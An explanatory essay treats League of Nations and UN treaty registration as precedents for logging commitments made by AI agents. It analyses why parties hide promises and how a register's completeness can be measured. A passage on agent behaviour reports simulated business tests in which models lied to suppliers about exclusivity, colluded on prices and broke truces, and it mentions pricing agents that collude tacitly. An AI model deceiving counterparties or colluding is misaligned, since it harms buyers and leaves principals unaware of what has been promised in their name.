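# Treaty registration and public filing systems as precedents for logging AI agents' commitments

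## Hidden commitments and what a public register does

A public register is an official record in which people must enter certain promises or relationships. Governments keep registers of treaties, large shareholdings, lobbyists, agreements between competing firms, and loans secured by the borrower's property. They keep them all for much the same reason, which is that some promises harm people who don't know about them. A register lets those people, or an official acting for them, find out about the promises.

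Companies now use AI agents that make promises to customers and suppliers. Proposals such as *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) would have each agent sign a statement of the rules it works under and anchor it in a shared record. This would be a register kept by software, and it would raise problems that registrars of treaties, shares and loans have long dealt with: what parties must file, what happens to promises they leave out, and how anyone finds out that a promise is missing.

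### How an AI agent commits its principal

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes actions, including dealing with other agents, for a person or organisation called its principal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and starts again. A single question and answer has no such loop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of systems in use, includes only agents that can do most tasks independently but still rely on their principals for critical decisions. Whether closing a deal counts as critical depends on how the principal has set the agent up.

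A commitment is a promise that limits what its maker will do later, whether or not a court would enforce it. An agent makes one when it sends a message that the other side can reasonably take to bind the principal, such as a promise to deliver a month's output to only one customer. "Promise" here describes what the system does and doesn't imply humanlike understanding or intent. Reid and colleagues give the same warning about their use of "negotiate" and "collude".

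A message alone may not bind anyone. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) ask what would show that an agent's acceptance of a supplier's offer is an authorised commitment. They want evidence linking the exact terms accepted to the authority the principal delegated and to the stock or money set aside for the deal. That link breaks easily. For example, a compliance check may cover Monday's offer while the agent accepts Tuesday's revision. A digital signature shows which account produced a record, but not whether the account's holder may bind the company.

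The principal may also not know what its agent has promised. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what a principal specifies and what its agent does at run time, so the agent can develop a bargaining strategy that the principal neither asked for nor knows about. A sales manager who makes a secret promise at least knows about it, but an agent's promise may be unknown to anyone at the company, which then cannot file it.

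### One delivery, two buyers

Suppose a supplier's agent sells a scarce component. In the morning it promises the supplier's entire March output exclusively to buyer A, and in the afternoon it promises the same output to buyer B. Each buyer can see only its own conversation, where nothing looks wrong. Both turn other suppliers away and plan their production around the delivery. In March one of them gets nothing. That buyer may have a good claim for damages, but the money will come long after its factory has stopped.

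A subtler version uses a side agreement, an unfiled promise that changes the meaning of a filed one. The supplier files contracts giving buyers A and B half of its output each in a shortage. Its agent then sends B a private message promising it first call on everything. Buyer A may now be worse off than if there were no register, because it relied on the filed contract.

Ordinary commercial confidentiality makes a double promise hard to spot. Eberhardt and Habiba describe an airline whose agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Each hotel may see only its own exchange, and only the airline can compare the three deals. In the scarce-component example, the supplier is in the airline's position, so no other party can notice its double promise.

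Agents have produced conduct of this sort in simulations. Andon Labs runs a test where a model manages a simulated business for a year, starting with $500. The magazine Inc. quotes the company's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which finished with about $8,017, had been "lying to suppliers about exclusivity" and colluding on price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, joined or proposed schemes to coordinate prices. Over the whole set of runs it went back on 11 truces, while GPT did so twice and Kimi once. These tests are evidence that current models can make false promises, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do so at work, because the tests set a hard profit target and no customer lost real money.

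Companies have not yet deployed agents in the ways the tests examine, either. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to one another and most kept customer-facing agents on narrow tasks. The double promise is still mostly a prospect, though consumers' own agents have started to use companies' services as customers.

### Five choices

Anyone who sets up a register makes five choices, some of them by default.

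1. What parties must file. Any boundary invites displacement, which means moving a deal into a form that the rule does not cover. If the supplier must file promises of exclusive delivery, its agent can offer B "priority" instead, or a rebate so generous that no other order is worth filling. The rule must also say which version counts, since a filed draft tells A little about the final terms.

2. Who files. The supplier has every reason to leave its second promise out. Buyer A has every reason to enter the first. A rule can therefore put the duty on the party that gains from the record, but this fails when both sides prefer secrecy, as B and the supplier do with their side agreement.

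3. By when. A deadline of thirty days suits people who negotiate for weeks. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, software agents are easy to copy and can act much faster than people, and within thirty days an agent could sell the same output many times over. The strict alternative is that a commitment takes effect only on filing.

4. Who checks. A registrar can accept whatever arrives, look only at its form, or investigate whether it is true. A survey of blockchains and AI, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), considers the "Agent Cards" in which agents advertise their capabilities, and calls them self-claims. Posting them on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, does not make them accurate. Nor does it help with completeness, the property that everything which should be in the register is in it. A ledger protects only the entries that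 reach it.

5. What happens to an unfiled commitment. The law can fine whoever should have filed. It can also impose loss of effect, under which nobody can enforce or rely on the unfiled commitment, either at all or against certain parties. Under the partial form, B could still sue the supplier over the side agreement but could not use it to take A's half of the output.

### Registration, publication and confidential filing

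Registration enters a commitment in the record, and publication lets outsiders read it. A registrar can date and store a document without showing it to anyone, which lets the parties later prove what they agreed and when. But this does not help buyer A unless A, or someone acting for A, can see the entry that concerns B.

Publication has drawbacks even for an honest business. In the airline case, it would show each hotel what its rivals charge, which is awkward for the hotels and possibly bad for the airline, since sellers who can see each other's prices find it easier to keep them high. Publication is also hard to reverse. On the network Eberhardt and Habiba used for their design, deleting a record does not remove copies that others have already made.

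Confidential filing with an authority falls between the two, since an official reads the entry but the public and competitors do not. An official holding both of the supplier's promises could reject the second without telling B anything about A's price, but only if the official checks the filings. Cryptography offers another middle option. Reid and colleagues list methods that let an agent certify a claim, such as having sufficient funds, without revealing its bank balance. A supplier's agent might similarly certify that no one else has a claim on March's output, though the certificate could cover only filed promises.

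### When concealment pays

A simple condition describes the choice that a party faces. It conceals a commitment when

G > pF + L

Here G is the gain from secrecy, p the chance of discovery, F the penalty on discovery, and L the value the party loses because its unfiled commitment has no effect.

The first part of the condition comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calculates the expected punishment, to a first approximation, by multiplying its probability by the penalty, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts the same as $100. L is an addition for registers, where the law can also take away the benefit of the deal.

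Suppose the gain from secrecy is 100, the chance of discovery is 5% and the penalty is 200, so the expected penalty is 10. If the unfiled commitment keeps its full effect, L is 0 and the party conceals, since 100 > 10. If the party would lose 120 in effect by concealing, its total expected loss is 130 and it files. The penalty contributes almost nothing to that result, because 120 would exceed 100 even with no chance of discovery. Loss of effect works without an inspector, because a party that wants a court to enforce its promise has to present the promise there, and the missing entry then comes to light.

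With L at 0 and discovery at 5%, a fine would have to reach 2,000 (100 divided by 0.05) to have the same effect. *Probability of cartel detection an application to the peruvian case* (2026) states this rule for firms that fix prices, saying that the fine should at least equal the illegal profit divided by the probability of detection. Stigler saw two difficulties with very heavy penalties. If a minor assault and a murder carry the same punishment, nothing in the law deters the assailant from murder. Any real system also punishes some innocent people, which in a register would include the firm whose clerk missed a deadline. Becker adds a common view among people with judicial experience, that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity. If they are right, a 5% chance of losing 2,000 deters less than a 50% chance of losing 200, although the expected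 loss is 100 in both cases.

L deters only parties who need an outsider to enforce their deal. Suppose B's secret priority is worth 200 to B, and there is a 60% chance that the supplier will break its promise if no court will enforce it. By concealing, B gives up 60% of 200, which is the 120 used above. If the supplier instead badly needs B's orders next year and would break its promise only 5% of the time, L falls to 10, the right-hand side falls to 20, and B conceals. A deposit or a credible threat would have the same effect as the future orders. So would a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically once coded conditions hold, which Reid and colleagues list among the devices for making agents' promises binding. When the program already holds the money, neither side needs a judge, and L is close to 0 unless the platform's operator refuses to carry out unfiled deals.

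Loss of effect penalizes the party that holds the promise. When B cannot enforce the side agreement, the supplier loses nothing and may be glad of the release. Neither F nor L reaches an AI agent directly. Reid and colleagues note that agents have transient identities and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. F and L fall on the principal, and they change the agent's conduct only so far as the principal builds them into the agent's instructions and controls.

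### Measuring what is missing

The number of filings is a poor measure of a register's completeness, because the register doesn't show how many commitments should have been filed. A register with 5,000 entries is 25% complete if parties made 20,000 commitments that belonged in it, while one with 900 entries is 90% complete if they made 1,000.

Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. The US Federal Trade Commission could report for fiscal 1966 that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles, but Stigler complained that such an agency had no criterion for judging the figures. Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, points out that a rise in detected cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit competition among themselves, can mean that the authorities have become better at finding them or that firms have become less afraid of forming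 them. An absence of cases is ambiguous too, because a rule may stop people from making harmful deals at all. Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi, in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement*, tried to measure that effect by using legal cartels to represent what would happen without enforcement. Their best estimate was that policy deters two thirds of the potential harm.

Four methods can give some information about commitments that nobody filed. One is to match the register against another record. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and checking what share of a later catch is marked. If court files turn up 50 commitments and the register holds only 10 of them, the register is about 20% complete. This estimate assumes that the two records are independent. But a party that hides a deal from the registrar probably hides it from other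 record-keepers too, and in that case the true figure is lower than 20%.

Ormosi adapted the method to firms in cartels that the European authorities detected between 1985 and 2005, allowing for firms to enter and leave, and concluded that less than a fifth of cartels are discovered. He treats this estimate as an upper bound because his data include only firms that the authorities caught at least once. He also reports an earlier study by Bryant and Eckard, which used how long detected cartels had lasted to estimate that the chance of being caught in any one year between 1961 and 1988 was no more than 13–17%. The 5% in the worked example is lower than either figure and is only an illustration.

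Audits are a more direct method, in which an inspector picks parties at random, reads their files and counts the commitments missing from the register. The sample gives an estimated rate for the whole population, but only if the parties wrote their deals down, which agents may not do. Reid and colleagues describe pricing agents that settle on high prices by watching each other, without exchanging any messages an auditor could find.

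Archives sometimes open after a fixed period or a change of government, as when the Bolsheviks published the Allies' secret treaties in 1917. They can show nearly everything that one party kept, but usually too late for anyone the secret harmed. Confessions come sooner if the law rewards them. Ormosi cites a study by Miller estimating that the US leniency programme of 1993 raised the rate of cartel detection by offering lighter treatment to members who came forward. But people are most likely to confess when a deal has already gone wrong or when they expect a partner to confess first, so confessions are least likely to reveal arrangements that still suit everyone in them.

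## The League of Nations rule on registering treaties

The first general register of treaties grew out of the disclosure of secret agreements. In November 1917 the new Soviet government began printing documents from the archives of the Russian Foreign Office in the newspapers *Izvestiya* and *Pravda*. Some were agreements among the Allies on how to divide the expected gains of the war. Italy, for instance, had joined the war after Britain, France and Russia secretly promised it Austrian territory. The *Manchester Guardian* published translations from December, and Buxton's *The Secret Agreements* collected the texts in a sixpenny pamphlet because, he wrote, misconceptions about them were widespread.

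The American president, Woodrow Wilson, responded to the outcry on 8 January 1918 by making "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" the first of his Fourteen Points. According to Hudson's *The Registration and Publication of Treaties* (1925), Wilson may have written the phrase without knowing what the secret treaties contained. He narrowed its meaning that June in a letter to his secretary of state, Robert Lansing, explaining that governments could still discuss delicate matters in private as long as they made no secret agreements.

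### Article 18

The peacemakers wrote the narrower aim into the Covenant of the League of Nations (1919), the founding document of the organisation they set up to keep the peace. Article 18 required members to register every new "treaty or international engagement" at once with the Secretariat, the League's permanent staff, which had to publish it as soon as possible. The penalty for not registering was full loss of effect: "No such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered."

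*The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson 2017), a history that draws on the archives of the League and several foreign ministries, shows that three Americans supplied the three parts of the rule. David Hunter Miller, legal adviser to the American delegation, introduced the requirement that treaties be made public. Lansing added registration with the Secretariat, an idea that a British official, Alfred Zimmern, had also had. Wilson contributed the provision that no treaty is binding until registered. Under Miller's clause alone, a reader would have had to search every government's publications. Lansing's clause created one place to look, and Wilson's was meant to give governments a reason to file there.

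The Secretariat worked out the details in a memorandum that the League's Council approved on 19 May 1920. The memorandum opens the first volume of the League of Nations' *Treaty Series* (1920). Under its broad reading of Article 18, members had to file anything by which governments intended to create legal obligations, whatever its title, including treaties with states outside the League. They had to file by the day they meant it to take effect, and one party could file alone. British officials, apparently unaware of the memorandum, circulated a competing plan under which only the host government would file a treaty with many parties. Donaldson reports that the Secretariat resisted because registration would then have depended on one government's diligence.

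The memorandum's only safeguard against side agreements was a suggestion that parties deposit a complete copy of the treaty, with every attached protocol, and an "authentic statement" that the text represented the treaty's full contents. The Secretariat had no means of checking the statement. It undertook to supply courts and private persons with certified extracts from the register but accepted no legal liability for their contents.

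### The Franco-Belgian accord

The rule's first serious test came within four months. On 7 September 1920 Marshal Foch and the chiefs of staff of the French and Belgian armies signed an accord on what the two armies would do if Germany attacked again. The Belgian government approved it in a letter to Paris on 10 September, and the French government replied with its own approval on the 15th. The letters appear in *Das internationale Statut Belgiens* (Hymans 1933), a German law journal's reprint of a 1931 speech to parliament by the Belgian foreign minister, Paul Hymans. In them, both governments declared that each state remained free to set its own military burdens and to judge whether the event that the accord provided for had occurred, but they did not name the event.

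On 2 November the Belgian prime minister, Léon Delacroix, sent the two letters to the League and withheld the accord. He explained in his covering note that the accord concerned only an unprovoked German attack, but the published entry left this out. The Secretariat entered the letters as number 56 on 4 November and issued a certificate of registration. Anyone who consulted the register could learn that France and Belgium had a military agreement, but not what it required them to do.

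Sir Eric Drummond, the League's secretary-general, had foreseen the difficulty. Donaldson quotes a memorandum of 1 October in which Drummond concluded that the Secretariat must "rely on the pledged word of France and Belgium" that the accord contained nothing contrary to the Covenant. The omission was also openly acknowledged. Hudson quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour telling the Council in February 1921 that the understanding "included a secret and purely technical chapter" which, in the interests of peace, its makers could not publish.

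The secrecy brought Belgium a decade of suspicion. Critics at home and abroad claimed that hidden political clauses had made the country a French satellite, and Hymans conceded that the sparse wording of the entry may have encouraged such legends. The full text was published in 1999 in the French series of diplomatic documents.

### What an unregistered treaty was worth

In November 1920, Drummond and Dionisio Anzilotti, an Italian jurist on the Secretariat's staff, debated whether an unregistered agreement was binding. As Donaldson reconstructs the exchange, neither thought that Article 18 gave members an unconditional duty to register, so in their view a government could decline to file and accept the consequences. Anzilotti held that parties who accepted an unregistered agreement as binding had "moral" obligations under it. Drummond thought the agreement lay wholly outside the League's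 knowledge, created no duty of any kind for other members, and held its parties "only for such time as both feel bound by them". The disagreement made little practical difference to a secret ally, who could not call on the League to enforce the promise under either view.

The French version of Article 18 left some room for this reading, since it emphasized the Secretariat's duty to register treaties and not the members' duty to submit them. At the first Assembly of all League members, Tommaso Tittoni of Italy took a position close to Anzilotti's. He said that an unregistered treaty still existed between its signatories but that they could not appeal to the League to have it observed.

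The Council then appointed a committee of five jurists. Three were legal advisers to the foreign ministries of Britain, France and Belgium, so both governments whose filing had raised the question had a lawyer on the committee. The committee reported in August 1921 that a treaty exists once the parties properly consent, and that neither can then back out alone. In its view, the duty to perform is suspended until the treaty is registered. Under this reading, a state that had promised another a loan in an unregistered treaty could not declare the promise void, but the other state could not demand the money until somebody registered the treaty.

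This reading made the sanction easy to escape, because one party could register a treaty without the other's help. A government could keep a treaty secret for years and register it on the day a dispute arose. In 1923 two rapporteurs to the Institute of International Law, Adatci and De Visscher, went further and proposed that registration should be retroactive, making every obligation due from the date the treaty became final. Secrecy would then only have delayed a party's claim to what it had been promised.

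The committee also proposed amending the text to bar parties from invoking an unregistered treaty before the Council, the Assembly, the League's court or any other League body. This was close to the weaker sanction that the drafters of the United Nations Charter adopted in 1945. The *Manchester Guardian* headed its report "A Threat to the League". Lord Robert Cecil, one of the Covenant's strongest British supporters, agreed that minor engagements needed some exemption but disliked the committee's solution. The Greek delegate, Seferiades, proposed a much stricter rule that would have made registration depend on a treaty's content. If the Council unanimously found a treaty contrary to international public order, the Secretariat would not register it and it would not exist in law.

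The Assembly postponed a decision in 1921, and the defenders of the original text secured another postponement in 1922. Adatci and De Visscher believed that the Assembly had at least provisionally approved exemptions, including one for technical arrangements that carry out a treaty already on the register. Hudson thought their report overstated what the Assembly had done. The disagreement mattered because the exemption for technical arrangements might have covered Balfour's "purely technical chapter". The wording of Article 18 did not change, and members never settled what it meant.

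### Unregistered treaties before judges

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's court at The Hague, was the natural place to settle whether unregistered treaties had legal effect. After almost fourteen years of practice, Hudson (1934), in *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice*, found no case in which the Court had refused to give effect to an instrument because it was unregistered. In August 1924 the judges relied on a protocol signed at Lausanne to hear a Greek claim against Britain, six days before the protocol was registered. In 1925 they based much of an opinion about the Polish postal service in Danzig on an agreement that was not registered until 1931.

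Those two cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because each instrument had a party that was not a member of the League. A note in Hudson's 1934 article is stronger evidence. The Court had repeatedly taken jurisdiction from special agreements, the treaties by which two states submit a dispute to judges, when both states were members and neither had registered the agreement. Hudson knew of only two that anyone had registered. The Court was therefore drawing its authority from treaties that, on the plain words of Article 18, were not binding, and it never explained why. But the parties had openly brought these agreements to the Court, which never had to rule on a treaty that its parties had tried to hide.

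Hudson learned of only two disputes in which a government had pleaded non-registration. In 1928 Mexico was defending claims by French nationals before a commission that the two countries had set up by treaty. The commission had existed for three years when Mexico's agent argued that the treaty was not binding because France had not shown that it was registered. France registered it within weeks. The commission's president, the Dutch jurist Verzijl, apparently did not know this when he gave his opinion in October. He accepted that an unregistered treaty between two members could not be binding, even before a tribunal independent of the League. But he let the claim go ahead because Mexico was not a member at the time.

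In 1923 El Salvador signed a treaty with its four Central American neighbours under which none would recognise a government that came to power by a coup. General Martínez took power in El Salvador by a coup in late 1931. His government gave notice in December 1932 that it would leave the treaty from January 1934. In August 1933, before the withdrawal took effect, the National Assembly unanimously declared that the treaty did not exist, because nobody had registered it. All five signatories had been members of the League when they signed, so the text of the League's rule supported the argument.

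In both disputes the treaty was public, and a government used the sanction to get out of it once it had become inconvenient. If both signatories forgot to file a treaty, either could later get out of it the same way.

### What the filing figures cannot show

Governments submitted 128 treaties in 1921, the League's first full year, and 350 in 1926, after which the number tapered off, according to Donaldson, who uses Hudson's counts. By 1934 the *Treaty Series* ran to 144 volumes and 3,223 numbered instruments. This was a success for publication, since an earlier attempt to create an international union for publishing treaties had collapsed at a conference in Berne in 1894.

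The totals don't show how complete the register is. Donaldson says they certainly fall short even of the number of treaties that governments printed in their own national collections. Between 1920 and 1930 the British Empire filed the most treaties, followed by Germany. France filed considerably fewer than Britain, China and Siam filed 13 each, and Persia filed four. These differences could reflect secrecy, a small foreign ministry or a lack of treaties to file. The totals also include the Franco-Belgian accord, whose incomplete entry, number 56, counts the same as a complete treaty.

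British officials could not say which agreements were missing from the register. In January 1927 the Treasury resisted registering an agreement with Uruguay about captured German ships, arguing that it was an executive arrangement and not a treaty. A Foreign Office official noted that there must be "a considerable number of such agreements that we have not registered", some of which his own ministry had never seen. That July the foreign secretary, Sir Austen Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that he was not aware of any unregistered treaty since 1919, according to Hansard, the record of its debates. Both men could be right if calling a deal an arrangement took it out of Article 18, in which case governments could avoid registration by changing the label.

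The same year, Britain and Italy reached a written understanding about the eastern shore of the Red Sea. Foreign Office staff disagreed over whether it was an international engagement or a "gentlemen's agreement" without legal force. Ten years later Anthony Eden, as foreign secretary, stated the British side of it in Parliament, but the government still kept the existence of written terms secret. Three years after Chamberlain's assurance, his successor, Arthur Henderson, was more careful. He said that unregistered military treaties might exist, that his government could not know the contents of treaties meant to stay secret, and that unregistered treaties would be invalid (Hansard, 1930).

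Hudson thought in 1934 that governments had failed in a clear duty to register treaties in "a relatively few cases", but he could count only the cases he had heard of. Donaldson used archives, and her evidence suggests a wider practice of annexes, unpublished notes and doubtful labels. Her archives came from only a handful of foreign ministries, though, so they can't show how often governments failed to register treaties either. Leaks were an unreliable substitute for registration. In March 1924 a German newspaper printed what it took to be a secret Franco-Czech military treaty. The text was a fake, so the Czech foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, was able to declare that he had never signed a secret treaty and never would.

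### Ethiopia in 1926, Poland in 1939

Publicity could help a weak state if it came early enough. In December 1925 Britain and Italy exchanged notes promising to back each other's requests to Ethiopia, which had joined the League two years before. Britain wanted to build a dam at Lake Tana, and Italy wanted a railway across the country and a zone of economic influence. Ethiopia's regent, Ras Tafari (later Emperor Haile Selassie), protested to the League in June 1926, and the League printed the correspondence in its official journal. Both powers then stated that they intended no pressure and that Ethiopia remained free to decide.

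Ethiopia won public promises that it could quote later, without any help from Wilson's clause. It needed to know about the notes and have somewhere to complain. Donaldson observes that it could in theory also have argued that the notes broke Article 20, under which members undertook not to make engagements inconsistent with the Covenant. The promises did not stop Italy from invading in 1935.

There was no such warning in August 1939. On the 23rd, Germany and the Soviet Union published a non-aggression treaty and signed a secret protocol that divided Poland and the Baltic states into spheres of influence. Germany had left the League, but the Soviet Union was still a member, and the 1920 memorandum had made clear that members must register treaties with non-members. Poland, which had the most at stake, could not protest against a protocol it had never seen. The American government published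 the protocol from captured German archives in 1948.

Two days after the Nazi-Soviet signing, Britain and Poland concluded an agreement that also had a published part and a secret part. In the published part, each promised to help the other if a "European power" attacked it. A secret protocol, which the parties described as an integral part of the agreement, specified that the power was Germany. The British government admitted in Parliament that October that German aggression had been its main concern, but it did not publish the protocol until 1945. Newspaper readers could have guessed the protocol's central term, but Britain was among the founders of the register, and the 1920 memorandum had called for parties to deposit this type of attachment.

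### Why the sanction deterred so little

Secret allies did not expect to suffer the loss that Wilson's clause could impose. In the earlier condition for when concealment is worthwhile, L was close to zero for a military alliance, because no ally in the 1920s planned to go to court to make another send its army. France and Belgium were likely to fight together because a German attack on one would endanger the other. In the German and Soviet case, the two armies occupied Poland within weeks, and by then neither government needed the other's signed commitment.

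In their correspondence over their alliance, France and Poland gave little thought to whether an unregistered treaty was valid. In February 1921 they agreed on a political accord, which they later published with one article missing, and a secret military one. The French conceded in an official note of January 1922 that the military accord also contained articles "of a genuinely political character", which fixed when the two countries had to cooperate. Both sides nevertheless treated it as an ordinary contract. French officials wanted its clauses carried out "strictly and without delay", and the Poles, annoyed by slow military credits, insisted that France had promised the credits without reservation. Neither side argued that the accord was not binding because it was unregistered.

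The sanction operated only if someone raised that objection, and only a party had reason to. According to Hansard, when the British government was asked in July 1930 about the Franco-Belgian, Franco-Polish and Czech-Romanian agreements, it answered that a secret attachment to a registered treaty would not be binding if either party disputed it. This rule did not help states harmed by the secrecy. The American lawyer Charles Cheney Hyde had compared Article 18 to statutes that make certain unwritten contracts unenforceable. Hudson preferred to compare it to the recording of land sales, which aims to protect third persons. Hudson's comparison fits the purpose of Article 18 better than its operation. A later buyer can win the land from the holder of an unrecorded deed, but Poland gained nothing from the nullity of a protocol that had never bound it.

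A penalty might have filled the gap, and Article 16 of the Covenant allowed the Council to expel a member for violating any of its undertakings, including the duty to register. The League used this power only once, against the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland. The Secretariat was in no position to press members for more treaties, since it struggled to fund the proofreading and printing of those it did receive. Donaldson finds that it also had a reason to read Article 18 narrowly, because a broad reading meant confronting powerful members and being seen to lose.

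Article 18 did change how governments kept secrets. France and Belgium made a point of filing something, and France and Poland artificially separated a political text they could show from a military one they could not. This care suggests that openly defying the rule would have done a government some political harm, at least in a democracy with critics in parliament and the press. These practices also meant that the existence of an alliance was often public while its terms, which neighbours needed to know, were hidden.

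## Treaty registration under the United Nations Charter

The United Nations adopted the League's idea of a treaty register but not its rule that an unregistered treaty has no binding force. Article 102 of the UN Charter, in force since 24 October 1945, requires members to register "every treaty and every international agreement" with the Secretariat as soon as possible, and requires the Secretariat to publish them. The only penalty for not registering a treaty is that its parties may not rely on it before any UN organ, including the Security Council, the General Assembly and the International Court of Justice.

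### Why the drafters weakened the sanction

When the Charter's drafters met at San Francisco in 1945, twenty-five years of argument had not settled how Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant affected an unregistered treaty. The rule had also helped governments that wanted to escape a commitment, such as El Salvador's in 1933. Under the Charter, the ordinary law of treaties decides whether a treaty binds its parties, and registration affects only where they can invoke it.

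Read literally, Article 102 bars only a "party" from invoking an unregistered treaty before a UN organ, so a state outside the treaty may cite it where the signatories cannot. If two governments secretly agreed to divide a neighbour's coastal waters and the text leaked, the neighbour could read it out in the Security Council, but neither signatory could rely on another clause in reply. This at least handicaps the governments that kept the secret. The treatment of arbitration is harder to defend. A tribunal that two states set up for themselves is not a UN organ, so they can hold each other to an unregistered treaty there, in private, and never file it. Article 102 is narrower here than the League's rule, at least as the president of the Franco-Mexican commission read that rule in 1928.

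As under the League's rule, a single party can also remove the bar by registering the treaty late, since Article 102 sets no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". L, in the earlier condition for when concealment is worthwhile, is therefore small for almost everyone. A party that wants a UN organ's help has to give up secrecy first, but it loses nothing by having waited.

### Unregistered agreements before the International Court

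In 1960, Ethiopia and Liberia brought cases against South Africa over South West Africa, now Namibia, which South Africa governed under a League mandate that nobody had registered under Article 18. In 1962 the Court rejected the argument that the lack of registration made the mandate void. It reasoned that if the mandate were void, South Africa would never have had legal title to the territory, and that the League had in any event published the mandate in its official journal.

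The leading decision on Article 102 is Qatar v. Bahrain. The two states disputed the Hawar Islands and the sea boundary between them. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes recorded that the parties could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice after May 1991 if Saudi mediation had not settled it. Qatar applied to register the minutes in June 1991 and sued on 8 July. Bahrain's foreign minister maintained that he had signed a political statement and had not meant to make a legally binding agreement. Bahrain also argued that Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes showed that Qatar had not considered them a treaty either.

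On 1 July 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the minutes were an international agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, because their terms set out commitments to which the two governments had consented. The private intentions of Bahrain's minister did not matter. The Court acknowledged that parties may not invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN organ, but held that non-registration or late registration does not affect an agreement's validity. It therefore drew no inference from Qatar's delay and accepted the registration, which Qatar had made just before it sued.

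Registration can count as evidence that a document is a treaty, though it does not by itself make it one. In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum about their claims to the continental shelf, and Kenya registered it that June. When Somalia later sued over the sea boundary, it denied that the memorandum was a binding treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 2017 that it was, mainly because of its wording, but also noted that Kenya had registered it and that Somalia had waited almost five years to protest. A government therefore runs some risk if it ignores what others file about it.

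There is no well-known case in which a UN organ has refused to hear a party because its treaty was unregistered. The *Repertory of Practice*, the UN's digest of how its organs apply the Charter, lists no decisions from 1995 to 1999 bearing on the application of Article 102. This may be because a party can register its treaty before the problem arises, as Qatar did, or because opponents and judges seldom raise the point. Either way, the sanction has at most led parties to register some treaties shortly before a dispute.

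### How a treaty enters the register

Under regulations that the General Assembly adopted in 1946, a treaty can be registered only once it is in force between at least two parties. Provisional application counts as being in force for this purpose. By May 2020 the Secretariat had registered about 1,756 treaties that had entered into force provisionally, according to the United Nations secretary-general's report *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2020). But if two members sign a treaty on sharing a river and apply none of it until they ratify it, a state downstream may learn nothing about it from the register for years after the signing.

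Once the treaty is in force, either government can submit it. The submission must include the text in every language in which the treaty was concluded and a statement certifying that the copy is true and complete. According to the United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2017), an earlier report by the secretary-general, the copy must include every annex that forms an integral part of the treaty. The certifying statement gives the treaty's title, the date and place of conclusion, and when and how it entered into force. For a treaty with many parties, the submission normally comes from the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original. If a single party submits such a treaty, the Secretariat declines it and asks the depositary to submit it.

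The Secretariat's Treaty Section then checks whether the submission is a written agreement, governed by international law, between parties able to make treaties. The *Repertory* of the United Nations gives an example from the late 1990s, when the Secretariat declined to register an agreement between a UN agricultural fund and the Brazilian state of Bahia because such a state does not usually make treaties under international law. The review concerns the kind of document submitted, so it cannot uncover an annex that the government left out unless something in the text reveals it.

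If the document passes, the Secretariat usually registers it within a month of submission. The Treaty Section immediately posts the certificate and the main details on its website, and posts the original text soon afterwards. The Secretariat then has the treaty translated into English and French, the only step that regularly takes years, and prints the result in the *United Nations Treaty Series*.

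The UN Secretariat depends on what governments send. It reminds them in its standing *Note by the Secretariat* that the obligation to register rests on the member state.

### The pending file and Switzerland's old treaties

The Secretariat's only routine check for completeness is to look for references in a treaty to other agreements that have not been registered. If an unregistered agreement is essential to applying the treaty, the Secretariat puts the treaty in a "pending" file and requests the agreement. If it is not essential, the Secretariat registers the treaty and still requests the agreement.

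This improves on the League's practice. In 1920 the League registered the French and Belgian letters approving a military accord, although the accord was missing. Under present practice the letters would presumably have gone into the pending file, since they meant little without the accord. But governments can still hide a side agreement by keeping any reference to it out of the main text. The check would have missed the German-Soviet protocol of 1939 because the published treaty did not mention it.

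Switzerland joined the United Nations only in 2002 and has since tried to register all its new agreements. According to the 2020 United Nations report, the Secretariat postponed registering many of them because they referred to unregistered treaties that Switzerland had made before joining or just after. Switzerland had no evident wish to hide those older treaties. It expected other states with a backlog of unregistered treaties to have the same problem.

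It proposed that the Secretariat register such treaties despite the reference, or at least "file and record" them, the procedure for documents that fall outside the duty to register. It promised to catch up on its older treaties and asked the Secretariat, at the very least, to keep postponing such submissions to avoid discouraging states that were starting to catch up. The secretary-general reported the proposal without endorsing it.

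The Swiss amendment would have put more treaties into the register sooner. It would also have removed the Secretariat's only leverage, since a government whose new treaty was already registered would have less reason to look for the old one. A provisional entry noting that a related agreement is missing would keep some of that pressure and let readers see the gap. Under the present rule, a reader who finds nothing in the register cannot tell whether a treaty is pending or was never filed.

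### Who files and who does not

Between 1945 and May 2020, the Secretariat received more than 73,000 treaties and 130,000 related actions, such as accessions and amendments. In its 2017 report, the United Nations put the rate at more than 1,400 treaties a year over the previous decade, 10% more than in the decade before. In the same report, the secretary-general acknowledged that nobody can determine how many treaties states have made since 1945, and that a "significant number" of those in force had never been registered, though he did not estimate the share.

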